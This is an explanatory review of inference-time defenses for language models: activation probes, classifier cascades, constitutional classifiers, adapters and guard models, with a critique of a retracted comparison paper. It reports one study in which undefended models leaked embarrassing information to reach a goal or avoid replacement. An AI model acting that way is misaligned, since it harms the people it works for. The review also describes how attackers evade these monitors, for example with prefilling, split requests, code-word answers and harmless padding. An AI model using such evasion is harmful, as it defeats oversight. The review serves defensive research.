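A low loss means the disclaimer fits. If L falls below 2.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% per token, the system stops and returns a refusal.

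Detection depends heavily on when the check happens. In one of the paper's examples, an answer about identity theft, the loss fell from 4.37 after the harmless introduction to 0.16 in the middle of the harmful advice, then rose to 5.29 after a closing sentence about protecting people. A single check at the end would have missed the harmful advice. When Qwen2.5 7B was checked only at the end, AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack that builds up a library of strategies, succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 73% against the undefended model. Checking during the answer cut the success rate to 4%.

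Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model on about 1,000 examples to widen the gap between harmful and harmless text. The copy checks for harm while the original writes the answer. They tested the method with seven attacks on 520 AdvBench requests, using Llama Guard 3 as the judge. The table shows their reported defense success rates converted to attack success rates (ASR).

| Defense | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
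|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 87.7% |
| SafeDecoding | 67.3% | 80.7% |
| SmoothLLM | 55.8% | 73.8% |
| Backtranslation | 14.5% | 24.9% |
| Self-examination | 19.9% | 6.4% |
| SafeProbing | 4.9% | 1.8% |

Backtranslation prompts the model to guess from its answer what the user wanted, then checks that guess. SafeDecoding nearly eliminated several attacks on Vicuna in Xu and colleagues' study, but it barely helps here.

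SafeProbing wrongly refused 18 of XSTest's harmless prompts on Qwen and 11 on Mistral, and left mathematics scores unchanged. Most of the benefit doesn't depend on the fine-tuning. On three of the attacks, the original Qwen model stopped 90% of attempts when it did its own checking, compared with 93% for the tuned copy. But the result depends on the disclaimer's exact wording. After AutoDAN attacks on Qwen, the average loss was 0.58 for "illegal and unethical" and 4.39 for "not allowed and harmful", so the same threshold would miss most attacks with the second phrase.

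The paper describes SafeProbing as more efficient than existing detection methods, but at the main setting it makes answers take 1.48 times as long, compared with 1.30 for self-examination. Checking 5% of steps reduces this to 1.12 and still stops most attacks. The method did less well on other models. In a smaller test, an attack called DRA, which makes the model reconstruct a disguised request, succeeded 25% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 39% on GLM-4 9B. The study didn't compare SafeProbing with an activation probe, or test SafeProbing against attacks tuned to defeat it.

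### Do probes learn harm or wording?

The main objection to probes is that they may learn what their training prompts look like instead of what makes them harmful. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset. The probes were almost perfectly accurate on new prompts from the same datasets. The table shows how probes trained on BeaverTailsEval (harmful) and Alpaca (harmless) performed on other datasets.

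| Model | Same datasets | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% | 85.6% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 79.2% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 99.6% | 87.6% | 21.0% | 36.2% |

These probes missed most of the unfamiliar harmful prompts, and using larger models did not help. One plausible reason is the format of the prompts. BeaverTailsEval consists largely of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench contain many instructions such as "Write a…". A probe that had learned to tell questions from instructions would score perfectly in training but label AdvBench prompts as harmless.

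Three further tests support this explanation. A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, usually exceeded 95% accuracy on the familiar datasets, so a probe could do well there without detecting meaning. In the second test, GPT-4o replaced the harmful words in the prompts but kept the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o rephrased these prompts, accuracy recovered to between 83% and 100%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of XSTest's harmless prompts, which contain words like "kill".

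Three of the models classified at least 96% of prompts correctly when asked directly, so the probes failed because of what they learned from narrow data. The accuracy figures may also overstate the problem. A new dataset can lower all the scores, and a fixed threshold then misses the harmful prompts even if they still score higher than the harmless ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show whether this happened.

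### Broader data, better questions and a second check

The obvious remedy is to train on more varied data. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) used 13 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary chat, testing the probe on each dataset after training it on the other 12. This is a fairer test of a deployed probe, because a developer is unlikely to train one on a single pair of datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reached an AUROC of 81% on HarmBench. That is fairly useful, but earlier work by Fomin found that scores were 8 to 16 points lower on held-out datasets than on those used in training.

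David and Fomin, who work at the security company Zenity, also tried adding a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. The probe reads the activation at the end of this instruction, and the software then discards the instruction so that it can't affect the answer. Adding the instruction raised AUROC by an average of 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma 4 12B, but only 0.6 on Qwen3.5 9B, where the probe already scored about 95%. On HarmBench, the Llama probe's score rose from 81% to 91%.

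Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B worked nearly as well, with a gain of 3.6 points on Llama. The request to classify seems to matter more than the criterion. David and Fomin don't claim that the probe detects actual harmfulness. A poor instruction can also make detection worse. Telling Llama to read the message carefully cut AUROC on one dataset from 83% to 63%.

Better pooling helped Google's probes handle long prompts after training on short ones, but it can't supply information about kinds of attack missing from the training data. It also doesn't fully prevent technical vocabulary from causing false alarms. He et al. report that long, harmless expert conversations still trigger them.

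The third remedy is to have a language model check the probe's alarms. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, describe their work as the first to combine probes and language models for monitoring. In the base-rate example, the probe raised 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Suppose a second model confirms 90% of the correct alarms and 5% of the false ones. About 86 correct and 50 false alarms remain, so 63% are correct instead of 9%. The second model, which uses more compute than the probe, has to read only about 1% of the traffic.

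Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system accepts the probe's classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends only the prompts in between to Gemini. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than using either the probe or Flash alone, though the error bars are wide.

In either arrangement, an attack that gets a low enough score from the probe never reaches the second model. An attacker who knows about the probe could try to get a low score, for example by surrounding the harmful passages with harmless text. He and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but they didn't test against such an attacker.

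## How is a written constitution enforced at inference time?

Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic, uses a constitution's written principles to guide the main model's training. Developers can also enforce a constitution while people are using the model. They can do this with a separate classifier, a small add-on to the model's own computation, or a guard model that reads the rules together with the request.

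### Turning rules into classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used the constitution to generate training examples. Anthropic's classifiers learned the rules from those examples and don't receive the constitution itself during use.

The constitution lists kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medications. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed list essential for limiting over-refusal. A classifier trained only on weapons questions and everyday chat might learn to flag any mention of chemistry.

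A language model without safety training writes requests for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. The developers create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, and they prompt a model to invent new attacks. They also add a large pool of harmless requests. To cover a new danger, they must edit the constitution, generate new data and retrain the classifiers.

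The system uses two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier reads the request and is also trained to block attempts to set up a code for the answer. The output classifier reads only the answer and gives a score at every token that predicts whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer.

Stopping an answer is irreversible, and the classifier's training takes this into account. If the scores for three tokens are 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the answer ends at the second token, and the low third score can't undo that. During training, Sharma and colleagues therefore gradually replace each score with the highest score so far, which gives 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7. A brief false alarm then counts against the classifier for the rest of the answer, as it would in real use.

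### How the first classifiers performed

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a domain. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An answer counted as a success if it contained at least half the detail of an answer from a model without safeguards. About 183 people actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417, though the estimate relies partly on the attackers' own reports.

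None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions at half detail, but nine contained answers to more than six. At full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. The best attacks mostly exploited the grading, either by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless or by producing very long answers that happened to include enough of the expected facts. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier raised an alarm.

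(A later summary, Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bug bounty on the first-generation classifiers. The 2025 paper reports none, so the summary may refer to a later program.)

The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which makes it unusable as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built better versions with far fewer refusals, but human attackers didn't get to target those. The results come from three different systems:

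| System | Rules cover | Test | Attack result | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | CBRN weapons | Human attackers | No report answered all ten questions | About 44% |
| Improved version | CBRN weapons | Prompts saved from the human test | Lower success rate than the prototype | About 1.74% |
| Improved version | Chemical weapons only | Automated attacks | Success fell from 86% to under 5% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |

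Combining the thousands of hours in the first row with the 0.38 points in the last would be a mistake. The 0.38 points represent about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The chemical-weapons version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

In a sample of the saved prompts, 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training. This rate is low probably because the attackers had reworded the questions so much. Ordinary safety training reduced it only to 14%. Adding the prototype's input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding its output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

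Sharma and colleagues also tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a classifier by prompting it instead of training it for the task. They tried three kinds of prompt, one of which included 32 examples. All three prompted versions let more attacks through than the trained classifiers, refused more ordinary requests and cost more to run.

### Judging the answer together with the request

The classifiers in that system miss different attacks. An attacker can split a harmful request into pieces and hide them in harmless text, which gets past the input classifier. An attacker can also have the model answer in innocent-sounding code words, which a classifier can't interpret if it hasn't seen the request. But two attacks of this type cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those scores suggests a better-designed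 attack could preserve more of the model's ability.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then checks it again alongside the answer as the model writes. The existing input classifier worked well in this role without special training. It used 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now had to process the answers.

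### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the cost with a cascade, which pairs a cheap check with an expensive one, as Kramár and colleagues did with their probe and Gemini. If the cheap check costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share q of traffic goes on to the second check, then

average cost = c₁ + q × c₂

Suppose the expensive classifier costs half as much as generating the answer. Running it on all traffic adds 50% to the cost. If a nearly free probe sends it 5% of traffic, the average added cost is 0.05 × 50%, or 2.5%. If the first check is instead a language model that costs a third as much as the expensive classifier and passes on 10% of traffic, the added cost is 16.7% + 5%, or about 22%, most of it from the first check.

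The cheap check can afford many false alarms, because an alarm leads only to a closer look.

Cunningham and colleagues built both kinds of cascade. In the two-stage version, a small language model passes about 10% of traffic to a classifier three times its size. In the final version, a linear probe reads the activations of all the main model's layers and passes on about 5.5%. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores (before their conversion to probabilities):

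final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −1, the final score is 0.65, so a high probe score can outweigh a negative classifier score. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. On about 7,000 saved attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a language-model classifier than the scores of two such classifiers agreed with each other. The probe and a small classifier together also stopped more attacks than two language-model classifiers together. However, the probe flagged more harmless science questions.

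For the human tests, Cunningham and colleagues used eight CBRN questions. They count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it yields answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. In the cost column, their version of the older input-and-output pair is set at 100.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
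|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier, a reduction that is easy to believe. The conference listing of *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a reduction of only 5.4 times because its abstract describes the two-stage cascade. Part of the reduction came from newer models and better software, which cut the larger classifier's compute to a third before the cascade was taken into account.

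The improvement in security is less certain because the counts are so small. The 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities at the older pair's rate and about 1.7 at the two-stage cascade's rate. Finding one is encouraging compared with 3.7, but it is almost no evidence of whether the probe version is safer than the two-stage one. Anthropic also changed the attackers' conditions for the two cascades by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the top reward to $35,000 and giving attackers sample questions with the grading criteria.

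The drop in refusals also depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%. The final system refuses slightly more than the two systems before it.

Attackers found no universal jailbreak in the final test, which took an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty program found one for the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A failure to find a universal jailbreak therefore depends on the particular group of attackers as much as on the system.

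### Constitutional adapters

*Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) uses a constitution to build a small add-on that changes the model's answer, whereas a classifier can only let the answer through or stop it.

Lowet and Kurzeja start with Claude's own constitution, a document of about 34,000 tokens on topics such as ethics, honesty and human oversight. Claude Opus 5 used it to write about 18,000 training documents, mostly stories about an AI character who behaves as the constitution describes, along with conversations about difficult dilemmas. None of the documents contains a jailbreak. They had first tried training on harmful requests and successful jailbreaks, but this generalized poorly to unfamiliar attacks.

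Claude also wrote a control set of about the same size, based on an invented handbook about careful work, with no ethical content. Lowet and Kurzeja train one add-on per set, keeping the main model's weights fixed, and subtract the control add-on from the constitutional one. The subtraction is meant to remove what the two sets share, such as their writing style, and leave the constitution's content.

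One form of the add-on is a steering method. At each layer, it computes

f(h) = max(0, w·h + b) × v

where training sets the weights w, the constant b and the direction v. The expression in front of v acts as a gate. If w·h + b is negative, the add-on does nothing. With f_C trained on the constitution and f_K on the control set, the activation becomes

h′ = h + α[f_C(h) − f_K(h)]

Suppose f_C has w = (1, −1), b = −1 and v = (4, −1). For the jailbreak at (3, 1) from the earlier examples, the gate is 1, so f_C(h) is (4, −1). If f_K(h) is (2, −1), the difference is (2, 0), and with α = 1 the activation moves to (5, 1). For the harmless request at (3, 3), w·h + b is −1, so f_C adds nothing.

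The other form is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds a small matrix ΔW to some of the model's weight matrices, so that W becomes W + αΔW. Like circuit breakers, it is a borderline inference-time method, although an operator can remove it to restore the original model.

The operator chooses α during use. A value of 1 reproduces the strength used in training. Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising α for a user who keeps trying jailbreaks, so that the model becomes more cautious without ending the conversation.

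They compared the adapters with an ordinary refusal vector, a short safety prompt and a prompt of about 7,700 tokens that condenses Claude's constitution. The main tests used Qwen3.5 4B, a small open model. The table converts their reported changes into absolute rates and averages the adapters' results over three training runs. "Fixed attacks" are four jailbreaks that don't change in response to the defense, and Crescendo and ActorAttack are multi-turn attacks. The coding column shows the share of BigCodeBench tasks solved.

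| Defense | Fixed attacks: ASR | PAIR: ASR | Crescendo: ASR | ActorAttack: ASR | XSTest: harmless requests refused | Coding tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 44% | 99% | 95% | 5% | 46% |
| Safety prompt | 13% | 26% | 96% | 90% | 10% | 44% |
| Constitution prompt | 12% | 19% | 99% | 92% | 13% | 45% |
| Refusal vector | 11% | 4% | 91% | 88% | 15% | 44% |
| Adapter, steering form | 11% | 14% | 84% | 51% | 26% | 38% |
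| Adapter, LoRA form | 4% | 3% | 75% | 59% | 24% | 25% |

The adapters' clearest advantage is against multi-turn attacks, which the prompts and the refusal vector barely affect. Even with the adapters, those attacks succeed more than half the time. The LoRA form also removes nearly half the model's coding ability, which is hard to reconcile with Lowet and Kurzeja's description of the loss as moderate. Results vary a lot between training runs, with the LoRA form raising XSTest refusals by anywhere from 7 to 35 points.

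The adapters also remain more effective than the prompts in long conversations. Lowet and Kurzeja put up to 65,536 tokens of a book about horses between the safety prompt and the attack. As the gap grew, both prompts lost their effect and eventually did worse than no prompt, probably because the model attended less to instructions so far back. The refusal vector and the adapters act at every token, so the padding made little difference to them.

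In 39% of trials simulating office work, the undefended model leaked embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid replacement. Both adapters cut the rate to about 3%, the refusal vector to 8% and the constitution prompt to 21%. The safety prompt didn't help. Such leaks are a different kind of failure from a jailbreak, and a weapons classifier has no rule against them.

Lowet and Kurzeja tested models with up to eight billion parameters, and the effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent on the three models other than Qwen. They didn't test attacks tuned against the adapter's internals or compare the adapters with a constitutional classifier. They tried more elaborate steering methods, including AlphaSteer, and report that these didn't consistently beat the plain refusal vector.

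### Guard models that read the policy

The best-known guard model that accepts a written policy is gpt-oss-safeguard, which OpenAI released in 2025. The operator puts the policy in the guard's system prompt, the instructions that come before the text it judges (*OwlSight*, 2026). The guard then writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict in a separate part of its output (*CourtGuard*, 2026). An online pharmacy's policy, for example, could allow questions about side effects and forbid advice on getting medicine without a prescription. To change the rules, the pharmacy edits the text, and the new rules apply from the next request.

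Llama Guard 4 can take a custom category, while Qwen3Guard has fixed ones. *AdaGuard* (2026) gave Qwen3Guard a policy anyway and notes that the guard still classified by its own categories. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets the operator choose which categories to check for each request and set the sensitivity from 0 to 1, but choosing categories does not let the operator write new rules. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of guards that judge text, with or without written reasoning, against policies that users write. These guards return only a pass or a fail, whereas AdaGuard's own model also lists the rules that the text breaks, which would help an operator who wants to treat different violations differently.

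*SafePro* (2026) tested a supplied policy on unsafe instructions for professional tasks. With a policy written for the test, gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion parameters) did far better than Qwen3Guard (eight billion). *SafePro* credits the custom policy and the written reasoning, but the difference in size could also have contributed. Both guards were much less accurate than general-purpose models simply told to act as safety judges.

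Sharma and colleagues found the reverse, with trained classifiers beating a prompted Claude. The most likely explanation is that their classifiers were trained on many thousands of examples of the exact policy they later enforced, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard had to apply an unfamiliar policy to a field its training may not have covered well. A guard that reads its policy is quick to update, but it may still misapply that policy to individual cases.

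### Narrow policies and broad ones

The strongest evidence for constitutional classifiers covers a very small part of a typical safety policy. The human attackers worked from ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in 2025 and eight in 2026, and every classifier they faced enforced rules about those weapons only. These tests do not show how the same design would handle fraud, harassment or cyberattacks.

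Broader rules probably mean more refusals. In Sharma and colleagues' improved system, refusals were 0.38 percentage points above the baseline with rules on chemical weapons and about 1.74% with rules on all CBRN weapons, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because one is an increase and the other a total. Later versions cut CBRN refusals to 0.05% or less, so better training can offset much of the effect of broader rules. But if a company added 20 policies that each blocked a different 0.05% of ordinary requests, its system would refuse 1% of them. The refusal rate would also depend on the subject, since harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart in fields such as cybersecurity.

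A broad policy would also make the cascade use more compute. The cascade adds little compute when only about one exchange in 20 looks even slightly suspicious. If the rules covered so many subjects that the probe sent 40% of traffic to the classifier, the classifier in the earlier example would add 20% to the compute used for generation instead of 2.5%.

The measure of success, whether an attacker finds a universal jailbreak, is also narrow. It makes sense for weapons, because building a weapon takes many steps and a novice needs help with most of them. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model in which an attacker gets a detailed answer at each step 60% of the time, the rate of their most successful attacker. If a project needed detailed answers at all ten of its steps, the chance of getting them would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A phishing email takes only one answer, so a defense that lets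 through six answers out of ten would be nearly useless against phishing, however well it did on the weapons test.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) applies the constitutional approach to a wider range of harms, using an input classifier with openly available weights. For each area of harm, its constitution describes legitimate uses that the classifier should allow, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. The developers use these descriptions to write harmless examples that have the same subject and vocabulary as harmful ones but a different intent.

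## What happened when steering and probing were compared directly?

Steering and probing both need access to a model's activations, so a developer with that access must choose between them or combine them. In June 2026, Mitra, an independent researcher, published a paper that tested both on the same models and attacks. In November 2026, Mitra added a note to the first page saying that the paper's empirical results are not supported because of errors in the evaluation code. The main studies of each method left out the other, so there is currently no good evidence about which works better.

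For details, the note points to a list of known issues in the paper's code repository. Without that list, it's unclear what the errors were, which results they affected most, or whether they made the defenses look better or worse.

### What the paper claimed

Mitra wrote that no systematic comparison of inference-time safety methods existed. Sheng and colleagues had in fact compared several steering methods a year earlier, but their study included no probe. Mitra's comparison had five conditions:

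- no defense
- static steering, which adds the same refusal vector to every request
- CAST, which adds the vector only when a condition holds
- AlphaSteer, which computes a different push for each activation
- probe-gated steering, in which a linear probe reads the prompt's activation and turns the refusal vector on if its score is above 0.3.

The seven models had between 7 and 31 billion parameters and came from the Mistral, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The five attack types were GCG, AutoDAN, DeepInception, prefilling and intent laundering, Golchin and Wetter's term for removing the cues that reveal that a request is harmful. The full comparison covered 175 combinations, but the paper's tables give results for only four of the models, or 100 of them.

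The main claim was that defenses that use the prompt's activations to determine how to intervene miss prefilling attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening words of the model's answer. The chief example was AlphaSteer, which supposedly stopped almost all other attacks on Mistral and Llama but let through a large share of the prefilling attacks.

Mitra's remedy was to check later, after the model has written five tokens. The software averages those tokens' activations at one layer and gives the result to a linear probe. If the probe's score is above 0.5, the software stops the answer and substitutes a refusal. Mitra reported that this probe and AlphaSteer together stopped nearly all the attacks.

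The note removes support for all of these results, both successes and failures. It also doesn't show that AlphaSteer can resist prefilling, which was not among the seven attacks in Sheng and colleagues' main tests.

### Warning signs in the printed results

The paper contained many signs of problems before the note appeared. The figures below are evidence about the quality of the test, not about how well any defense works.

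The most obvious sign of a problem is that several defenses made almost no difference. On Gemma 2 9B, the reported rates correspond to 41 successful attacks out of 180 with no defense, 41 with static steering, 41 with CAST, 40 with probe-gated steering and 47 with AlphaSteer. On Qwen2.5 7B, 35 or 36 attacks succeeded in every condition. A refusal vector applied to every request usually makes a model refuse nearly everything, so a vector that changes nothing probably has the wrong settings or isn't being applied.

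Sheng and colleagues had tested three of the same models against an attack of the same name, AutoDAN, with very different results:

| Model | Defense | AutoDAN success: Sheng and colleagues | AutoDAN success: Mitra (not supported) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 95% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | CAST | 26% | 65% |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlphaSteer | 2% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 98% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | CAST | 73% | 5% |
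| Qwen2.5 7B | AlphaSteer | 0% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 52% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CAST | 49% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlphaSteer | 1% | 0% |

Some of these gaps come from the attacks, since a defense can't show much improvement when almost no attacks succeed without it. Mitra's AutoDAN prompts were template-based and rarely worked on Qwen or Llama even with no defense. The GCG suffixes for five of the seven models had been optimized against Mistral, and none of them succeeded on Gemma 2. GCG, AutoDAN and DeepInception together succeeded on only 4 of 120 prompts on undefended Llama.

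But weak attacks can't explain AlphaSteer's result on Gemma, because AutoDAN worked on undefended Gemma. The steering settings are a more likely cause. Mitra steered every model at layer 14, with a strength of 1.3 for the refusal vector and 1.0 for AlphaSteer. Layer 14 is close to the middle of Llama's 32 layers but at most a third of the way through Gemma 2, since one of the paper's probes reads that model's layer 42. Mitra listed the fixed layer as a limitation. The right strength also varies widely between models. Sheng and colleagues show AlphaSteer's effect at strengths from 0 to 0.4, so Mitra's value was two and a half times their highest.

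The samples were also small, with 40 prompts for each attack and 20 for intent laundering. Mitra reports a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 65% when 20 of 40 attacks succeed. Many of the differences between defenses were smaller than the width of that interval.

Chance does not explain everything, however. On both Mistral and Llama, AlphaSteer's printed failure rate against prefilling was 82% in the original software environment and 50% in a later one. For Mistral, the main difference between the environments was an update of the library that runs the models, from version 5.5.4 to 5.7.0. Mitra attributed the change to small numerical differences between versions. Such differences can flip a few borderline answers, but here 13 of 40 changed, so a reader could reasonably have suspected a fault in the code. In a larger test with 200 prefilled prompts, the rate was 75% on both models.

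The environment affects the conclusion as well as the exact figure. On Llama in the original environment, prefilling succeeded 53% of the time without a defense, and AlphaSteer appeared to make the attack much more effective. In the later environment, the rate was 50% with or without AlphaSteer. The main table for Mistral takes its undefended row from the original environment and its AlphaSteer row from the later one, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of the defense.

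### Judges and tests that missed obvious changes

Mitra judged most results with a keyword check, then had a language model, Gemma 4 31B, judge some of the answers again. With the language model as judge, the success rate of intent laundering rose from 20% to 70% on Llama with the two-probe defense, which combines probe-gated steering with the later check. On Mistral, the success rate of DeepInception rose from 0% to 40%. Both attacks are subtle, so a keyword check is likely to miss some of their successes.

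The keyword check also made errors in the other direction. With AlphaSteer and the later probe combined, it counted three prefilled attacks on Mistral as successful because the answers opened with the attacker's agreeable words, though the rest of each answer was gibberish. The language model judge counted them as safe, which is reasonable if all that matters is whether the attacker got usable instructions. But a model that produces gibberish is not a working product, and a zero attack success rate can hide this. The paper's tables show the language model's judgments only for Mitra's own combined systems, so the comparison with CAST and static steering depended entirely on the keyword check.

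The utility test should also have raised suspicion. Under all five conditions, Mistral correctly answered exactly 129 of 250 questions (51.6%) from MMLU, the general-knowledge test. CAST and probe-gated steering could leave every answer unchanged if they never act on these questions. But static steering acts on every question, so an identical total would be a notable coincidence. Mitra concluded that MMLU is insensitive to the damage steering does, but it's equally possible that the steering wasn't switched on during the test.

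Llama Guard 3 also did implausibly badly. Mitra reported that it flagged none of 80 answers to prefilling and AutoDAN attacks on each of two models, Mistral and Llama, although 70–100% of the answers were harmful. That percentage conflicts with the main table, where AutoDAN succeeded on undefended Llama only 3% of the time. The guard's failure to flag any answers is also hard to reconcile with the large reductions it achieved in *Logit-Gap Steering*. It may have received its input in the wrong format, which should be checked first.

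Mitra's results for his own probe were inconsistent. According to the abstract, no prefilled attack succeeded against it on any of the seven models, but the main table lists a success rate of 8% (3 of 40) on Mistral. The paper also gives three different figures for the share of standard prefilled attacks the Mistral probe stopped (82%, 12% and 0%). Mitra traced the 12% to saved probe weights that no longer worked after a software change and advised readers to retrain the probe.

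There was also good reason to doubt that the probe detected harm. It never stopped an answer to the 50 ordinary harmless prompts, which supported a claimed false positive rate of zero. But when Mitra put the prefilled words from the training attacks before answers to harmless requests, newly trained probes stopped 92.5% of the answers on Mistral and 85% on Llama. Mitra acknowledged that the probe was largely recognizing phrases such as "Sure, here is". A simple text filter could also find these phrases.

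To Mitra's credit, readers can see most of these problems in the paper, which reports confidence intervals, the change between environments and the disagreements between judges. But much of this is in the appendices, and the abstract still presents the main results confidently.

### Did the paper test the real CAST?

The original CAST compares an activation with a condition vector computed from harmful and harmless prompts. To compute this vector, Lee and colleagues first average the activations over all the tokens of each example. They choose the condition's settings with an automated search based on F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. They also steer at several layers. Most of their experiments, including this search, take less than an hour to repeat.

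Mitra's version skips the search. It measures the cosine similarity between an activation and a harmless reference, and adds the refusal vector at layer 14 if the similarity is below 0.3. Mitra describes this as matching the published condition. The original can also steer when a similarity is below a threshold, but it measures similarity to a different vector and derives the threshold from data.

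In the two-number example, the harmless activations average (2, 2). The jailbreak at (3, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to that average, and the plain harmful prompts at (5, 0) and (7, 2) have similarities of 0.71 and 0.87. None is below 0.3, so Mitra's version would not steer any of them, whereas the original steered the jailbreak and left the harmless requests alone. Activations can share a large component that has nothing to do with harm, and that component also counts toward their similarity to the harmless average.

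Another table in the paper suggests the same problem in real models. It gives average similarities to the mean of 50 harmless prompts, again at layer 14. With prefilled words, the average fell from 0.80 to 0.24 on Mistral and from 0.71 to 0.29 on Llama. If CAST's reference was similar, the condition would usually have ignored requests without prefilling and acted on many with it, which is the opposite of the paper's main claim. These averages come from the same unreliable experiments, so they can't show what CAST does, but they conflict with Mitra's explanation of why it failed.

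### Does the theoretical argument survive?

Mitra's note maintains that one part of the paper still stands, a theoretical argument about "activation-cone" defenses. These decide whether to act by measuring how closely an activation matches a reference built from harmless ones. In simplified form, the defense acts only if

a(h, R) < τ

where h is the activation, R is the harmless reference, a measures how well they match, and τ is the threshold. Suppose an attack produces an activation for which a(h, R) is at least τ. The defense won't act. Checking again at every token doesn't help if the activation continues to match the reference.

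This is correct, but it's close to true by definition, because a detector misses whatever it classifies as harmless. A perplexity filter likewise misses attacks with ordinary perplexity, and a guard model misses attacks it rates as safe. To learn something about prefilling, we also need to know whether it produces activations that match the harmless reference while still getting a harmful answer. The paper no longer answers that empirical question.

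Mitra tried to measure this for AlphaSteer, using 1,000 pairs of prompts per model, with and without prefilled words. The test measured the length of Ph, the part of an activation that AlphaSteer doesn't treat as harmless. A shorter Ph should mean a weaker push toward refusal. On Llama, prefilling shortened Ph in 89.5% of pairs, but by an average of only 0.30 from a starting length of 7.42, or about 4%. If the direction stayed the same, AlphaSteer's push would also shrink by about 4%, far less than the collapse toward zero that Mitra described. On Mistral, prefilling lengthened Ph in 92% of pairs.

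To explain the Mistral result, Mitra suggested that AlphaSteer pushes prefilled activations in the wrong direction, but left this for future work to verify. Even if that's right, the theoretical argument doesn't cover it, because the argument is about a defense that doesn't intervene, and here AlphaSteer would be intervening in the wrong direction. Mitra's proof sketch treats both cases as a failure to intervene, so it can't support the broader claim about prefilling.

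Where the defense reads the activation also matters. In the usual kind of language model, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Prefilled words come after the user's message, so they can't change any activation within that message. A probe that reads the message's last token would get exactly the same score with or without them. Prefilling can mislead a defense that reads the final token of the whole prompt, including the prefilled words, but a defense doesn't have to read there. (If the defense steers instead of stopping the answer, the refusal vector may still be too weak to overcome the prefilled words.)

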